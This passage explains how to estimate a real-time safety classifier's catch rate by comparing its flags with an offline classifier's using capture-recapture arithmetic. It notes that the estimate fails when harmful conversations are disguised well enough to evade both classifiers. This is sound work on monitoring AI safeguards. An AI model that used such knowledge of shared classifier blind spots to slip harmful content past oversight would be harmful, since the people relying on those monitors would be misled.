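Suppose the real-time classifier flags 90 conversations that turn out to be harmful, the offline one flags 60, and 54 appear on both lists. The estimated total number of harmful conversations is 100, so the real-time classifier caught about 90% of them. Reviewers have to read the flagged conversations to confirm they are harmful, but nobody has to generate new harmful examples.

The estimate assumes that harmful conversations missed by one classifier are no more likely to be missed by the other. This is doubtful when the same company trained both models on similar data. If there were another 100 harmful conversations disguised so well that neither classifier flagged them, A, B and C would stay the same, but the real-time classifier's true detection rate would be 45%.
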